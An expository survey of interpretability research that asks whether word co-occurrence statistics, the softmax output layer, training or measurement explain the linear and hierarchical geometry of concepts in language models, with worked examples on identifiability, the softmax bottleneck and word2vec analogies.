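# Whether next-token statistics and the output layer explain the linear and hierarchical geometry of concepts in language models

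## Concept directions, hierarchies and the output layer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Inside the model, text is represented as vectors, which are lists of numbers, often thousands of entries long. Researchers often find that differences in meaning correspond to simple geometric relationships between these vectors. For example, the direction from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the direction from "man" to "woman", and nested categories, such as animal, bird and owl, correspond to vectors that nest in a regular way.

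The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent concepts as directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that had used the phrase by December 2025, up from 16 by the end of 2023. The strong version of the hypothesis covers every feature that a network uses, while the weak version covers only some of them. Neither version explains where the linear geometry comes from.

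### From text to probabilities

A model splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. A stack of layers called transformer blocks then updates these vectors. Within each block, attention mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones. Models usually have 12 to 96 blocks or more (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, textbook chapter *Transformers*). The last block's output vector at the last token is the context vector λ(x), where x is the text so far. All the information from x that the model uses to predict the next token passes through λ(x).

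The output layer does the rest. For every token y in the vocabulary it stores an unembedding vector γ(y), and together these vectors form the unembedding matrix. The model takes the dot product of λ(x) with each γ(y), which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. This gives one number per token, the logit. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one:

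P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)), where the sum runs over all tokens y′.

Take a vocabulary of three tokens, vectors with two entries, and the context "She rules the country as its", with λ(x) = (1, 2).

| Token y | γ(y) | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (1, 0) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.117 |
| queen | (1, 1) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.867 |
| table | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0.37 | 0.016 |

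"Queen" is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as "king". To get that ratio one needs only the difference between the two unembedding vectors, because the sum in the denominator cancels:

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = (1, 2)·(0, 1) = 2.

The same holds for any two tokens in any softmax model, which is why differences between word vectors matter so much in what follows.

The model's weights start as random numbers. At each position in the training text, the loss is the negative log of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and gradient descent adjusts all the weights in small steps to reduce the average loss. These weights include the vectors for words such as "king", so no one has to set them by hand. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, many models also use weight tying, where the same vectors serve as starting vectors at the input and as unembedding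 vectors at the output, so their geometry has to suit both uses.

### Three meanings of "linear"

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguish three claims that are all called "linear". The oldest is about differences between words. If γ(queen) − γ(king) is parallel to γ(woman) − γ(man), and to the differences for other pairs that contrast only in gender, then their shared direction is the concept direction for male to female, even if their lengths differ.

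A researcher fits a linear probe after the model is trained, using contexts with known labels, such as English and French. The researcher searches for weights w and a constant b such that w·λ(x) + b gives the log-odds that the text is French, where λ(x) is the context vector. If the same weights work well on contexts not used in the fitting, the concept is linearly readable from the context vector.

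A researcher intervenes by adding a steering vector to λ(x), then checks whether the prediction changes in the intended respect and no other. In the example above, adding (0, −2) changes the context vector to (1, 0). "King" and "queen" now each have a probability of 0.47, while "king" is still 7.4 times as probable as "table".

Success in one sense does not guarantee success in another. Park and colleagues note that if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could partly track maleness because that would improve its guesses. The difference between the vectors for "king" and "roi" would not pick up maleness in this way. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) raise a more basic difficulty in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. A vector added to a representation and a vector used to read it are different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer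 stores both as lists of the same length. If we rescale the context space so that its second coordinate doubles, a steering vector's second coordinate must also double to have the same effect, while a probe's must halve to give the same reading. Two vectors that were parallel may therefore stop being parallel.

Such a change keeps parallel differences between unembedding vectors parallel, because it transforms them all alike, but it generally does not preserve right angles. Angles depend on the inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles in a space, and the ordinary dot product is only one of many possible choices. Claims that concepts are orthogonal therefore require choosing an inner product, while claims about gender directions often do not.

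### Taxonomies and WordNet

To test whether vectors follow a taxonomy, researchers need a taxonomy built independently of them. Most use WordNet, a hand-built database of English. Version 3.0 contains 117,798 nouns, as well as verbs, adjectives and adverbs (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Word Senses and WordNet*). WordNet groups near-synonyms into sets called synsets, each of which stands for one concept, and links the synsets by relations such as "is a kind of". An owl is a kind of bird and a bird is a kind of animal, so an owl is a kind of animal. Linguists call the narrower term the hyponym and the broader one the hypernym. The chain of hypernyms for "bass", in the sense of a singer, passes through singer, musician, performer, entertainer and person, and ends at "entity".

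"Bass" has eight noun senses, which also include a musical instrument and a fish. The chains for the singer and the instrument meet only at the abstract level of "whole, unit". An output layer that stores "bass" as a single token has one vector for all eight senses, so its tokens match the tree of concepts only loosely.

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) assign each attribute the set of tokens that have it. The set for "mammal", for example, contains "dog" and "cats". They treat one attribute as subordinate to another when its set lies inside the other's. From this they derive that the difference between the vectors for bird and animal is at a right angle to the vector for animal.

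### Co-occurrence and PMI

Text has regularities that we can count without a neural network. The simplest is co-occurrence, the number of times two words appear within a fixed distance of each other. The Wikipedia counts below are from *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)*, an appendix to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume that no other words exist.

| | cherry | strawberry | digital | information | Total |
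|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| computer | 2 | 0 | 1670 | 3325 | 4997 |
| data | 8 | 0 | 1683 | 3982 | 5673 |
| result | 9 | 1 | 85 | 378 | 473 |
| pie | 442 | 60 | 5 | 5 | 512 |
| sugar | 25 | 19 | 4 | 13 | 61 |
| Total | 486 | 80 | 3447 | 7703 | 11716 |

Raw counts mostly reflect how common the words are. "Information" and "data" have the largest count in the table, but both words are everywhere in it. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, corrects for this by comparing the observed frequency of a pair with the frequency that chance would give if the two words were independent:

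PMI(w, c) = log [P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c))].

For "information" and "data", the observed share is 3982/11716 = 0.340 and the chance share is 0.6575 × 0.4842 = 0.318. The ratio is 1.07, so the PMI, which is its base-2 logarithm, is 0.09. "Cherry" and "pie" occur together only a ninth as often as "information" and "data", but about 21 times as often as chance predicts, so their PMI is 4.38. "Cherry" and "computer" have a PMI of −6.7. A pair that never occurs together has a PMI of minus infinity, so practitioners often replace all negative values with zero. Another problem is that a few chance co-occurrences can give rare words a very high PMI.

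These tables summarize a text crudely, discarding word order and everything outside the window. A language model, by contrast, predicts each token from all the preceding text that fits in its input. If such crude tables already contain the geometry, the details of how the network computes may add little to the explanation.

### Gram matrices and eigenvectors

Comparing geometry across models, or between a model and a table of counts, requires a description that does not depend on how the axes are oriented. A Gram matrix, the table of all dot products between the vectors in a set, is one such description. Its diagonal entries are squared lengths, and the other entries give the angles once the lengths are known. Rotating all the vectors together leaves the matrix unchanged, and the matrix determines the vectors up to a rotation or reflection. Stretching the space does change the matrix, so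 it still depends on the choice of inner product.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only scales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. In a table of similarities between words, each eigenvector assigns one number to every word, describing a pattern across the vocabulary, and its eigenvalue gives the pattern's strength. If the vectors for "owl" and "hawk" each have squared length 2 and their dot product is 1, then their Gram matrix, the table of these dot products, has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). One eigenvector, (1, 1), has eigenvalue 3 and captures what the two birds share. The other, (1, −1), has eigenvalue 1 and captures how they differ. Scaling each eigenvector to length one and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the words coordinates, (1.22, 0.71) for "owl" and (1.22, −0.71) for "hawk", which reproduce the original lengths and dot product.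 With thousands of words, researchers keep only the few hundred strongest patterns, so each word's vector has a few hundred coordinates.

### Five places the geometry could come from

If the male-to-female differences in a model are parallel, or the difference between the bird and animal vectors is perpendicular to the animal vector, the output layer is the first place to look for an explanation. Softmax makes the log-odds between any two tokens a linear function of the context vector in every model, whether or not the tokens are related in meaning, so some linearity is true by construction. However, the formula does not determine which differences are parallel, and it describes only the last step of the computation. Lee and colleagues warn against using theorems about the final layer to justify claims about earlier ones.

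The data could explain parallels that the formula alone does not. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) observe in *All or None* that the mathematics also allows the differences between meaningless strings, such as "1fv0sywi" and "eq2op3te", to be parallel. The parallels that researchers find among pairs like "easy" and "easiest", or "lucky" and "luckiest", probably reflect regularities in what people write, since contexts that favour one superlative over its plain form tend to favour others too.

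The training algorithm may also shape the geometry. Park and colleagues point out that the loss depends on the vectors only through the probabilities. Many different arrangements of vectors give identical probabilities, and gradient descent ends up at one of them. If it tends towards a particular kind of arrangement, which is known as implicit bias, then some of the geometry is a by-product of the training algorithm.

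The measuring procedure can also introduce structure into the results. Before computing angles, researchers often whiten the unembedding vectors, changing coordinates so that the centred vectors have equal variance in every direction. They also average over overlapping word lists and work in spaces with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the reported orthogonality appears almost everywhere, including where it should not.

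The remaining possibility is that the model organises concepts in a way that none of these explains. For instance, it might place a rarely mentioned animal correctly in the taxonomy even though neither the text's statistics nor any tendency of gradient descent would put it there.

Geometry can be both determined by the data and learned by the model, but much of the dispute over these possibilities treats the two as alternatives. When a program fits a straight line to a set of points by starting from a random slope and improving it step by step, the points determine the final slope, but the program still has to find it. A language model's vectors also start out random, so if the text determines that gender differences end up parallel, training made them parallel. Showing that a pattern follows from word statistics explains why the model learned that pattern rather than another.

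The sources also interact, since a regularity in the probabilities produces parallel vectors only because the output layer computes log-odds from dot products. Useful experiments therefore change one source at a time and measure how the geometry changes. The shuffled control, for example, randomly reassigns the vectors to words and repeats the measurement, which removes the link between the vectors and the words' meanings and keeps everything else the same.

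| Possible source | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Output layer | The pattern appears in every softmax model, even with random weights or after training on scrambled text |
| Data | Vectors computed directly from word counts show the pattern, and editing the text to break the regularity removes it |
| Training algorithm | Two training methods reach the same probabilities on the same text but different geometries |
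| Measuring procedure | The pattern survives the shuffled control |
| Further organisation of concepts | The pattern fails to survive the shuffled control, and it follows the concepts where text statistics and training method predict something else |

The last row is the hardest to establish, since it depends on how good the rival predictions are. A mismatch between a model's geometry and a table of co-occurrence counts would be weak evidence for it, because the model trained on whole passages, whose statistics are far richer than counts of word pairs.

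## What the softmax output layer fixes and what it leaves free

The output layer is easier to analyse than the other possible sources of the geometry, because one formula describes everything it does. The analysis compares all the models that give the same next-token probabilities and looks for features that their vectors share, which researchers call identifiable. The probabilities cannot explain features that differ between these models, so something else must determine those features in a particular model.

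### Changes that leave every probability the same

Take any invertible matrix A, which is a linear change of coordinates that another matrix can undo, and any fixed vector c. Replace every unembedding vector γ(y) with Aγ(y) + c, and every context vector λ(x) with A⁻ᵀλ(x), where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A with its rows and columns swapped. The new logit is

A⁻ᵀλ(x)·(Aγ(y) + c) = λ(x)·γ(y) + A⁻ᵀλ(x)·c.

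The matrix cancels in the first term. The second term depends on the context but not on the token, so it adds the same number to every logit, and softmax removes it on dividing by the total. Here is the earlier example of "king", "queen" and "table" with an A that turns (a, b) into (a + b, b), and with c = 0:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| λ(x) | (1, 2) | (1, 1) |
| γ(king) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
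| γ(queen) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| γ(table) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Logits for king, queen, table | 1, 3, −1 | 1, 3, −1 |
| Angle between queen − king and table − king | 90° | 135° |

The probabilities stay the same, but the right angle is lost. If a set of differences is linearly independent (none is a linear combination of the others), some A makes them all perpendicular to one another and another A makes them nearly coincide. Whitening, the usual way to choose an inner product, amounts to choosing a particular A.

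The shift c also affects whether γ(bird) − γ(animal) is perpendicular to γ(animal), because γ(animal) depends on where the origin lies, and the probabilities do not determine the origin.

The shift cancels when one unembedding vector is subtracted from another, and parallel differences stay parallel, as they did under rescaling. The ratio of their lengths also stays the same, so a difference that is twice another before the change is still twice as long afterwards.

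### When two token differences are parallel

In a context x, the log-odds of "easiest" over "easy" are λ(x)·δ₁, where δ₁ = γ(easiest) − γ(easy). The log-odds of "luckiest" over "lucky" are λ(x)·δ₂, where δ₂ = γ(luckiest) − γ(lucky). If δ₁ = βδ₂ for some nonzero number β, then the first log-odds are β times the second in every context.

Conversely, suppose the log-odds are proportional in every context, with the same β throughout. Then λ(x)·(δ₁ − βδ₂) = 0 for every x. If every vector in the space is a combination of context vectors, only the zero vector has a dot product of zero with all of them, so δ₁ = βδ₂. Otherwise, δ₁ and βδ₂ can differ, but only by a component that never affects a logit. Marconato and colleagues prove more generally that two token differences are parallel, within the subspace that affects predictions, exactly when their log probability ratios are proportional in every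 context.

The following ratios are invented, with logarithms to base 2 to keep the numbers whole.

| Context | easiest : easy | log₂ | luckiest : lucky | log₂ | Quotient of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 : 1 | 3 | 4 : 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 : 64 | −6 | 1 : 16 | −4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 8 : 1 | 3 | 1 : 4 | −2 | −1.5 |

Contexts 1 and 2 are compatible with δ₁ = 1.5δ₂, but context 3 is not. Parallel differences need the same β in every context, so these differences cannot be parallel. Changing A or c or adding dimensions cannot make them parallel, because the probabilities themselves are incompatible with a single β.

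Exact proportionality is hard to satisfy. For instance, "lucky" is far more likely than "luckiest" after "happy-go-", for a reason that is unrelated to superlatives and has no counterpart for "easy". Parallels measured in real models are therefore approximate. An exact parallelogram, in which the two differences are equal, is a stricter condition because β must be 1 and the odds must match in every context.

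The equivalence does not involve meaning, so the nonsense strings of Marconato and colleagues can also have parallel differences, provided the probabilities of four such strings have the right symmetry. One could arrange this by replacing "easy", "easiest", "lucky" and "luckiest" with the four strings throughout an English corpus. If each string is a single token, a model trained in the same way on the altered corpus would end up with the same vectors under different labels, so any parallel between the original words would remain. If each string instead appeared in its own contexts, unrelated to those of the others, the log ratios would not be proportional and the differences would not be parallel.

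The output layer thus turns a regularity in the probabilities into parallel vectors, but the regularity must come from the text or from how the rest of the network generalises from it. Parallel vectors are also unlikely to arise by chance. For random vectors with 4,096 entries, the cosine between two unrelated differences is typically about 0.016 in magnitude, compared with 1 for parallel vectors.

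### What equivalent models have in common

The changes of coordinates above leave the probabilities alone, but there might be other, more drastic changes that do so as well. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, ruled this out under a condition that they call diversity. Their proof uses only the log-odds formula. Consider two models whose vectors have the same number of entries, d, and which give the same probabilities. Choose d pairs of tokens, and let L be the matrix whose columns are the differences between the paired unembedding vectors in one model, and L′ the corresponding matrix for the other. Equal probabilities mean equal log-odds, so

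L′ᵀλ′(x) = Lᵀλ(x) for every context x.

If L and L′ are invertible, then λ′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀλ(x). The matrix (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ is the same for all contexts, so a single linear map turns one model's context vectors into the other's. A similar argument applies to the unembedding vectors.

The diversity condition makes L and L′ invertible. It requires d linearly independent differences between token vectors, and therefore at least d + 1 tokens. Language models have more than enough tokens. The smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, has about 50,000, and its vectors have 768 entries. Random starting weights also make an exact linear dependence practically impossible at the start of training.

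No two separately trained models give exactly the same probabilities, so Roeder and colleagues also measured how close to linear the relationship is in practice. They ran about 2,000 sentences through four sizes of GPT-2 and compared the models' vectors using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear maps that make two sets of vectors as correlated as possible. The final-layer vectors were much more strongly correlated across models than the vectors from three earlier layers, to which the theorem does not apply. The theorem does not strictly apply to the final-layer comparison either, because the four models' vectors have different numbers of dimensions.

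Marconato and colleagues removed both the equal-length and diversity conditions. Without diversity, every context vector of a three-dimensional model could, for example, have 0 as its third entry. The third entries of the unembedding vectors would then have no effect on any logit. If two differences between unembedding vectors are δ₁ = (3, 0, 0) and δ₂ = (2, 0, 0), we can change them to (3, 0, 7) and (2, 0, −5) without altering any probability, but the angle between them goes from 0 to 135 degrees.

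They prove (Theorem 5) that such inert components are the only additional freedom. Once these are discarded, two models give the same probabilities exactly when invertible linear maps connect what remains. The remaining parts then have the same dimension in both models, even if one stores vectors of 768 entries and the other 4,096. This dimension, called the effective complexity, depends only on the probabilities.

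Theorem 15 shows that if two differences are parallel in the part of the space that affects one model's predictions, the corresponding differences are parallel in that part of every equivalent model. Outside that part, differences may be parallel in one model but not in another.

Theorem 14 concerns a different property, relational linearity, which connects the context vectors of different texts. Take the text "All roads lead to Rome" and append the question "What is the written language?" The model is linear for this question if one fixed matrix R and one fixed vector r satisfy

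λ(text + question) = Rλ(text) + r

for every text, at least in the directions that distinguish the relevant answers, such as "English" and "Italian". When this holds, the log-odds of "English" over "Italian" after the question are a linear function of the context vector before the question. A linear probe can then read the language directly from λ(text). The theorem states that, provided the directions involved affect predictions, either every model with the given probabilities has this property or none does.

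"All or none" explains why a property found in one model should also appear in others that predict the same things, but not what determines whether all or none of them have it. Softmax does not constrain how the context vector for a text relates to the vector for the same text plus a question, so whether R and r exist depends on the probabilities that the rest of the network has learned to produce.

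The theorems also don't explain why researchers often see parallels after projecting vectors onto the few directions in which they vary most. Large inert components would dominate such a projection and hide the parallels. Marconato and colleagues infer that these components are small in practice, and suggest that the choice of dimension, the architecture or the training algorithm keeps them small.

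### Fewer dimensions than tokens

A model's logits can be arranged in a table with one row for every context and one column for every token. Each logit is the dot product of a context vector and a token vector, both with d entries, so the table's rank, the number of linearly independent rows, is at most d. Vocabularies are usually much larger than d, so this bound limits the next-token distributions a model can express. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

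This compression does not explain the linear geometry, because limiting a model to d dimensions does not force it to reuse directions unless d = 1. In one dimension, all differences lie on a single line, so every pair is parallel. In two dimensions, any three differences are linearly dependent, but no two need be parallel. In general, the limit forces a linear relation among any d + 1 differences. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, that means a relation among 4,097 differences, which does not determine whether queen − king is parallel to woman − man.

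A small d also limits predictions less than the gap between d and the vocabulary size suggests. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability, to any desired precision, for a vocabulary of any size. For example, if the unembedding vectors lie at different points on a circle, a context vector that points at one of them gives that token the highest logit, and lengthening the context vector brings that token's probability close to 1. A small d instead restricts the distribution over all the remaining tokens.

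The rank limit accounts for little of the gap between the Pythia models, a family of open models, and their training data, at least on the contexts tested so far. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, took about 84,000 contexts from that data and counted which tokens followed each of them. Izzo then fitted logits of rank 2,560, the dimension of the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, directly to these counts, with no network to compute the context vectors. The fit was far closer to the counts than even the largest Pythia model was at the end of training. But the test favors low rank, because each context got its own freely adjustable vector and a model makes about 300 billion predictions in training, far more than the number of contexts tested. It is unknown whether the same rank would suffice for many more contexts.

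Rank can still affect how well a model trains. Godey and Artzi trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters that differed only in the rank of the output layer, from 32 to 4,096. Each increase in rank lowered the loss, and the rank-4,096 model reached the rank-32 model's final loss with about a sixteenth of the training text. They attribute the difference to the loss of most of the training signal as it passes back through the output layer. But lowering the rank also changes which predictions the layer can make. *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (2026) separates the two effects by reducing only the rank of the returning signal. It also points out that the part of the signal that does not get through still trains the output layer itself.

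Trained models also have low-rank structure that the output layer does not explain. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built larger tables in which each row is an opening text and each column pairs a continuation with a possible next token. Each entry is the model's logit for that token after the opening and the continuation. The output layer limits the rank of the columns for any single continuation, but different continuations produce different context vectors, so the same limit does not apply to the whole table.

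The table's singular values give the strengths of its independent patterns. In OLMo-7b, an open model, the strength of the i-th pattern fell roughly as i to the power −0.54. If strengths fall faster than i to the power −0.5, a fixed number of patterns approximates the table to a given accuracy however large the table grows. If they fall more slowly, the number needed for high accuracy grows in proportion to the table. Since 0.54 is only slightly above 0.5, the fixed number for OLMo-7b may still be very large. A smaller OLMo model had an exponent of only 0.37 before training, and its low-rank structure appeared early in training. The untrained model already had the usual softmax output layer, so the structure must come from training on text.

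### Why any two tokens are linearly separable

Each token has a region of context space in which it is the most likely next token. Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, show that these regions form a Laguerre–Voronoi diagram. An ordinary Voronoi diagram assigns each point to the nearest of several centres. The Laguerre version first subtracts a weight from each squared distance. Here the centre for token y is γ(y)/2 and the weight is |γ(y)|²/4, if the output layer adds no separate constant to the logits. Expanding the square gives

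|λ(x) − γ(y)/2|² − |γ(y)|²/4 = |λ(x)|² − λ(x)·γ(y).

The term |λ(x)|² is the same for all tokens, so the smallest weighted distance belongs to the token with the largest logit.

Regions of this kind are convex with flat sides, so a flat boundary separates any two of them. A linear classifier can therefore always distinguish contexts in which a model's top prediction is "owl" from contexts in which it is "hawk". This would be true even if the weights were random, so the classifier's success is no evidence that the model has organised its concepts linearly.

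A category, unlike a single token, corresponds to several regions taken together. Suppose the unembedding vectors are (1, 1) for "owl", (−1, −1) for "hawk", (1, −1) for "dog" and (−1, 1) for "cat". Each token then has one quadrant of the plane, with the birds in opposite corners and the mammals in the other two. A line can separate the quadrants of any two animals, but no line separates both birds from both mammals. Ma and Wolfinger give the exact condition for two categories to be separable, as a set of linear inequalities in the centres and weights. Whether birds can be separated from mammals thus depends on where training has placed the vectors, so finding that they can be is more informative than finding that two tokens can be.

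### Zero probabilities and nearly equal models

All of these results on equivalent models assume that the models assign the same probabilities, and there are reasons to doubt that trained models come close enough to this for the theorems to apply. One is that softmax gives every token some probability in every context, because an exponential is never zero. Some continuations never occur in real text, so no model of this form can match its distribution exactly, as Marconato and colleagues note. A model can approach zero probability only by making some logits ever more negative relative to the others, so there may be no best set of vectors for two training runs to converge to.

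The other reason is that two models can predict nearly the same probabilities and still have very different geometry. The usual measure of how much two models' predictions differ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages log(p/p′) over contexts and tokens, weighting each token by its probability p under the first model. The training loss equals the KL divergence from the data's distribution to the model's, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the model.

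Suppose two models agree in some context except on two unlikely tokens. One model gives "luckiest" a probability of 1 in 10,000 and "lucky" 1 in 1,000,000, and the other reverses these probabilities. The KL divergence in this context is negligible, about 0.0005, but the natural log of the ratio of "luckiest" to "lucky" is 4.6 in one model and −4.6 in the other. As the table of ratios showed, one reversed sign is enough to rule out a parallel.

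Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that two models can have nearly the same output distributions even when the whole geometry of their representations differs. They start with a model in which each context vector is closest in direction to one token's unembedding vector. They then build a second model by permuting the unembedding vectors among the tokens and moving the context vectors to match. Each context still gives the highest probability to the same token, but its vector has different neighbours. As the unembedding vectors grow longer, both models give nearly all the probability to that token. In a numerical example, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence between the models from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for linearly related vectors,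 stayed near 0.001.

Nielsen and colleagues found something similar when they trained image classifiers with two-dimensional vectors. The truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in one network, and between automobiles and horses in another. The test losses were almost equal, 1.19 and 1.18, and the mean canonical correlation was 0.55. However, the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, so their predictions were not close to identical.

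A different measure of closeness does control the geometry. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare two models' logits directly, after subtracting the average logit in each context, and take the root of the mean squared difference. They prove that a small logit distance guarantees that the vectors are nearly linearly related. A small KL divergence guarantees a small logit distance only if no probability falls below some minimum τ, and then only through the bound

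(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL divergence.

With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, since the probabilities sum to one. The factor in front of the KL divergence is then at least 23 million, so a divergence of 0.001 allows a squared logit distance of more than 23,000.

Nielsen and colleagues also tested what this means for concepts. They trained "teacher" networks on synthetic pictures of birds to recognise both the species and an attribute such as crest colour, then trained "student" networks to imitate only the teachers' species predictions. Students trained to minimise KL divergence identified the species correctly 93% of the time, slightly better than the teachers' 91%. But a linear probe recovered the attribute from these students' vectors only 6% of the time, compared with 92% for the teachers and 3% for guessing. For students trained on a version of the logit distance,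 the probe recovered the attribute 75% of the time. These are small image models with ten-dimensional vectors, and the experiment has not yet been repeated with language models.

Separately trained models often have similar vectors, even though the loss they minimise only weakly guarantees this. In experiments with synthetic data, Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks learned more similar vectors than narrow ones. The 2026 paper suggests that early training may also push models towards the same geometry.

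## How word co-occurrence produces analogies in word embeddings

If regularities in text make concept directions parallel, parallel directions should also appear in models much simpler than a transformer, such as word embeddings. A word embedding gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context, and the most common methods learn these vectors only from which words occur near each other.

### King minus man plus woman

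The best-known example came from a small language model. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, trained a recurrent neural network to predict the next word in 320 million words of broadcast news. Such a network reads one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. They took the vectors that the network had learned for words at its input. To answer "man is to king as woman is to what?", they computed

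x(king) − x(man) + x(woman)

and searched for the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result. The result was very close to the vector for "queen". When the match is exact, the four words form a parallelogram.

Mikolov and colleagues also wrote 8,000 questions about grammatical forms, such as "see is to saw as return is to what?". Guessing gets a small fraction of a percent of these right. Vectors with 1,600 entries, combined from several networks, got 39.6% right overall, 62.2% on verbs and 23.9% on adjectives. Latent semantic analysis, an older method that compresses a table of word counts, got only 16.5% with 320 entries per word, while network vectors of the same length got 28.5%. It therefore seemed that the network's vectors captured relations between words that count-based vectors did not.

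### What word2vec learns from pairs of words

Word2vec, which also appeared in 2013, has no recurrent network. Its best-known training method, skip-gram with negative sampling, slides a window over the text and pairs the word at the centre with each word near it. Every word has two vectors, u(w) for when it is the centre word and v(c) for when it is a neighbour. For each real pair, the program makes k fake pairs by keeping the centre word and drawing a neighbour at random, with common words more likely to be drawn. Training adjusts the vectors so that σ(u(w)·v(c)) estimates the probability that a pair is real, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

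Levy and Goldberg's *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014) derives the best value for each dot product. Let #(w, c) be the number of real pairs of w and c, #(w) and #(c) the number of real pairs that contain each word, and |D| the total number of pairs. Random drawing produces k·#(w)·#(c)/|D| fake copies of the pair on average. With x for the dot product u(w)·v(c), the part of the training objective that depends on x is

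#(w, c) log σ(x) + (k·#(w)·#(c)/|D|) log σ(−x).

This is largest where its derivative is zero, which means

#(w, c) σ(−x) = (k·#(w)·#(c)/|D|) σ(x).

Since σ(x)/σ(−x) = eˣ, the solution is

x = log [#(w, c)·|D| / (#(w)·#(c))] − log k = PMI(w, c) − log k.

The best dot product is therefore the log of the ratio of real to fake copies. In the Wikipedia counts given earlier, "cherry" and "pie" occur together 442 times. With k = 5, random drawing would produce about 106 fake copies, so the best dot product is ln(442/106) ≈ 1.43. For "information" and "data", which occur together only slightly more often than they would by chance, the best dot product is −1.54.

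The table of all these dot products is the product of two narrower matrices, one of word vectors and one of neighbour vectors. Levy and Goldberg therefore describe word2vec as factorising a PMI matrix shifted by log k.

The derivation assumes that every dot product can take its own best value. In general this requires vectors with about as many entries as there are words, an assumption *InfiniteWalk* (2020) also notes. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary had 189,533 words, while their vectors had between 100 and 1,000 entries. Vectors this short generally can't give every dot product its best value, and because frequent pairs weigh more in the objective, the largest errors tend to fall on rare ones. With k = 1 and 500 entries, the objective value for the trained vectors was 29.4% off the best possible value. *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019)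 derives the same target matrix without assuming long vectors, but short vectors can approximate that matrix in many ways, and the resulting geometries can differ.

Another difficulty is that most pairs of words never occur together, and no dot product can equal their PMI of minus infinity.

### When the parallelogram holds

The factorisation gives the dot products but does not explain why "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" should form a parallelogram. To see what that requires, suppose that all the dot products have their best values. PMI(w, c) equals log [p(c | w)/p(c)], where p(c | w) is the share of w's neighbours that are the word c. The dot product of u(king) − u(queen) − u(man) + u(woman) with v(c) is then

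log [p(c | king)/p(c | queen)] − log [p(c | man)/p(c | woman)].

If this is zero for every c, and the neighbour vectors span the space, the parallelogram is exact. The condition is therefore that

p(c | king)/p(c | queen) = p(c | man)/p(c | woman) for every word c.

The analogy "man is to woman as king is to queen" requires, for example, that if "she" is six times as common near "queen" as near "king", it is also six times as common near "woman" as near "man". In softmax models, a similar condition for equal token differences applies to whole contexts instead of single neighbouring words.

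*Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) shows that analogies form parallelograms if the words' co-occurrence ratios match and the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce the PMI matrix in full. It does not explain why the ratios would match, or why analogies also work in vectors with far too few dimensions to reproduce the matrix.

*A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2015) addresses low-dimensional word vectors by modelling how text is generated. In the model, a vector representing the current topic drifts slowly through d-dimensional space, and each word's probability grows exponentially with the dot product of its vector and the topic vector. Nearby words share almost the same topic, so two words co-occur often if their vectors point in similar directions. If the word vectors are spread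 evenly across directions, the PMI of two words is approximately their dot product divided by d.

That symmetry is the model's weak point. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) points out that the symmetry implies that the PMI matrix has d equal eigenvalues. In real PMI matrices, the eigenvalues vary widely, and the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues have recognisable meanings.

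Addition can also produce a parallelogram. If "man" + "royal" = "king" and "woman" + "royal" = "queen", then "king" − "man" and "queen" − "woman" both equal "royal". *Skip-Gram − Zipf + Uniform = Vector Additivity* (Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney, 2017) gives a theoretical justification for such sums, but it assumes that all words are equally frequent. Real word frequencies follow Zipf's law and fall steeply from common words to rare ones. Even in the small table of Wikipedia counts, "information" has 96 times as many co-occurrences as "strawberry".

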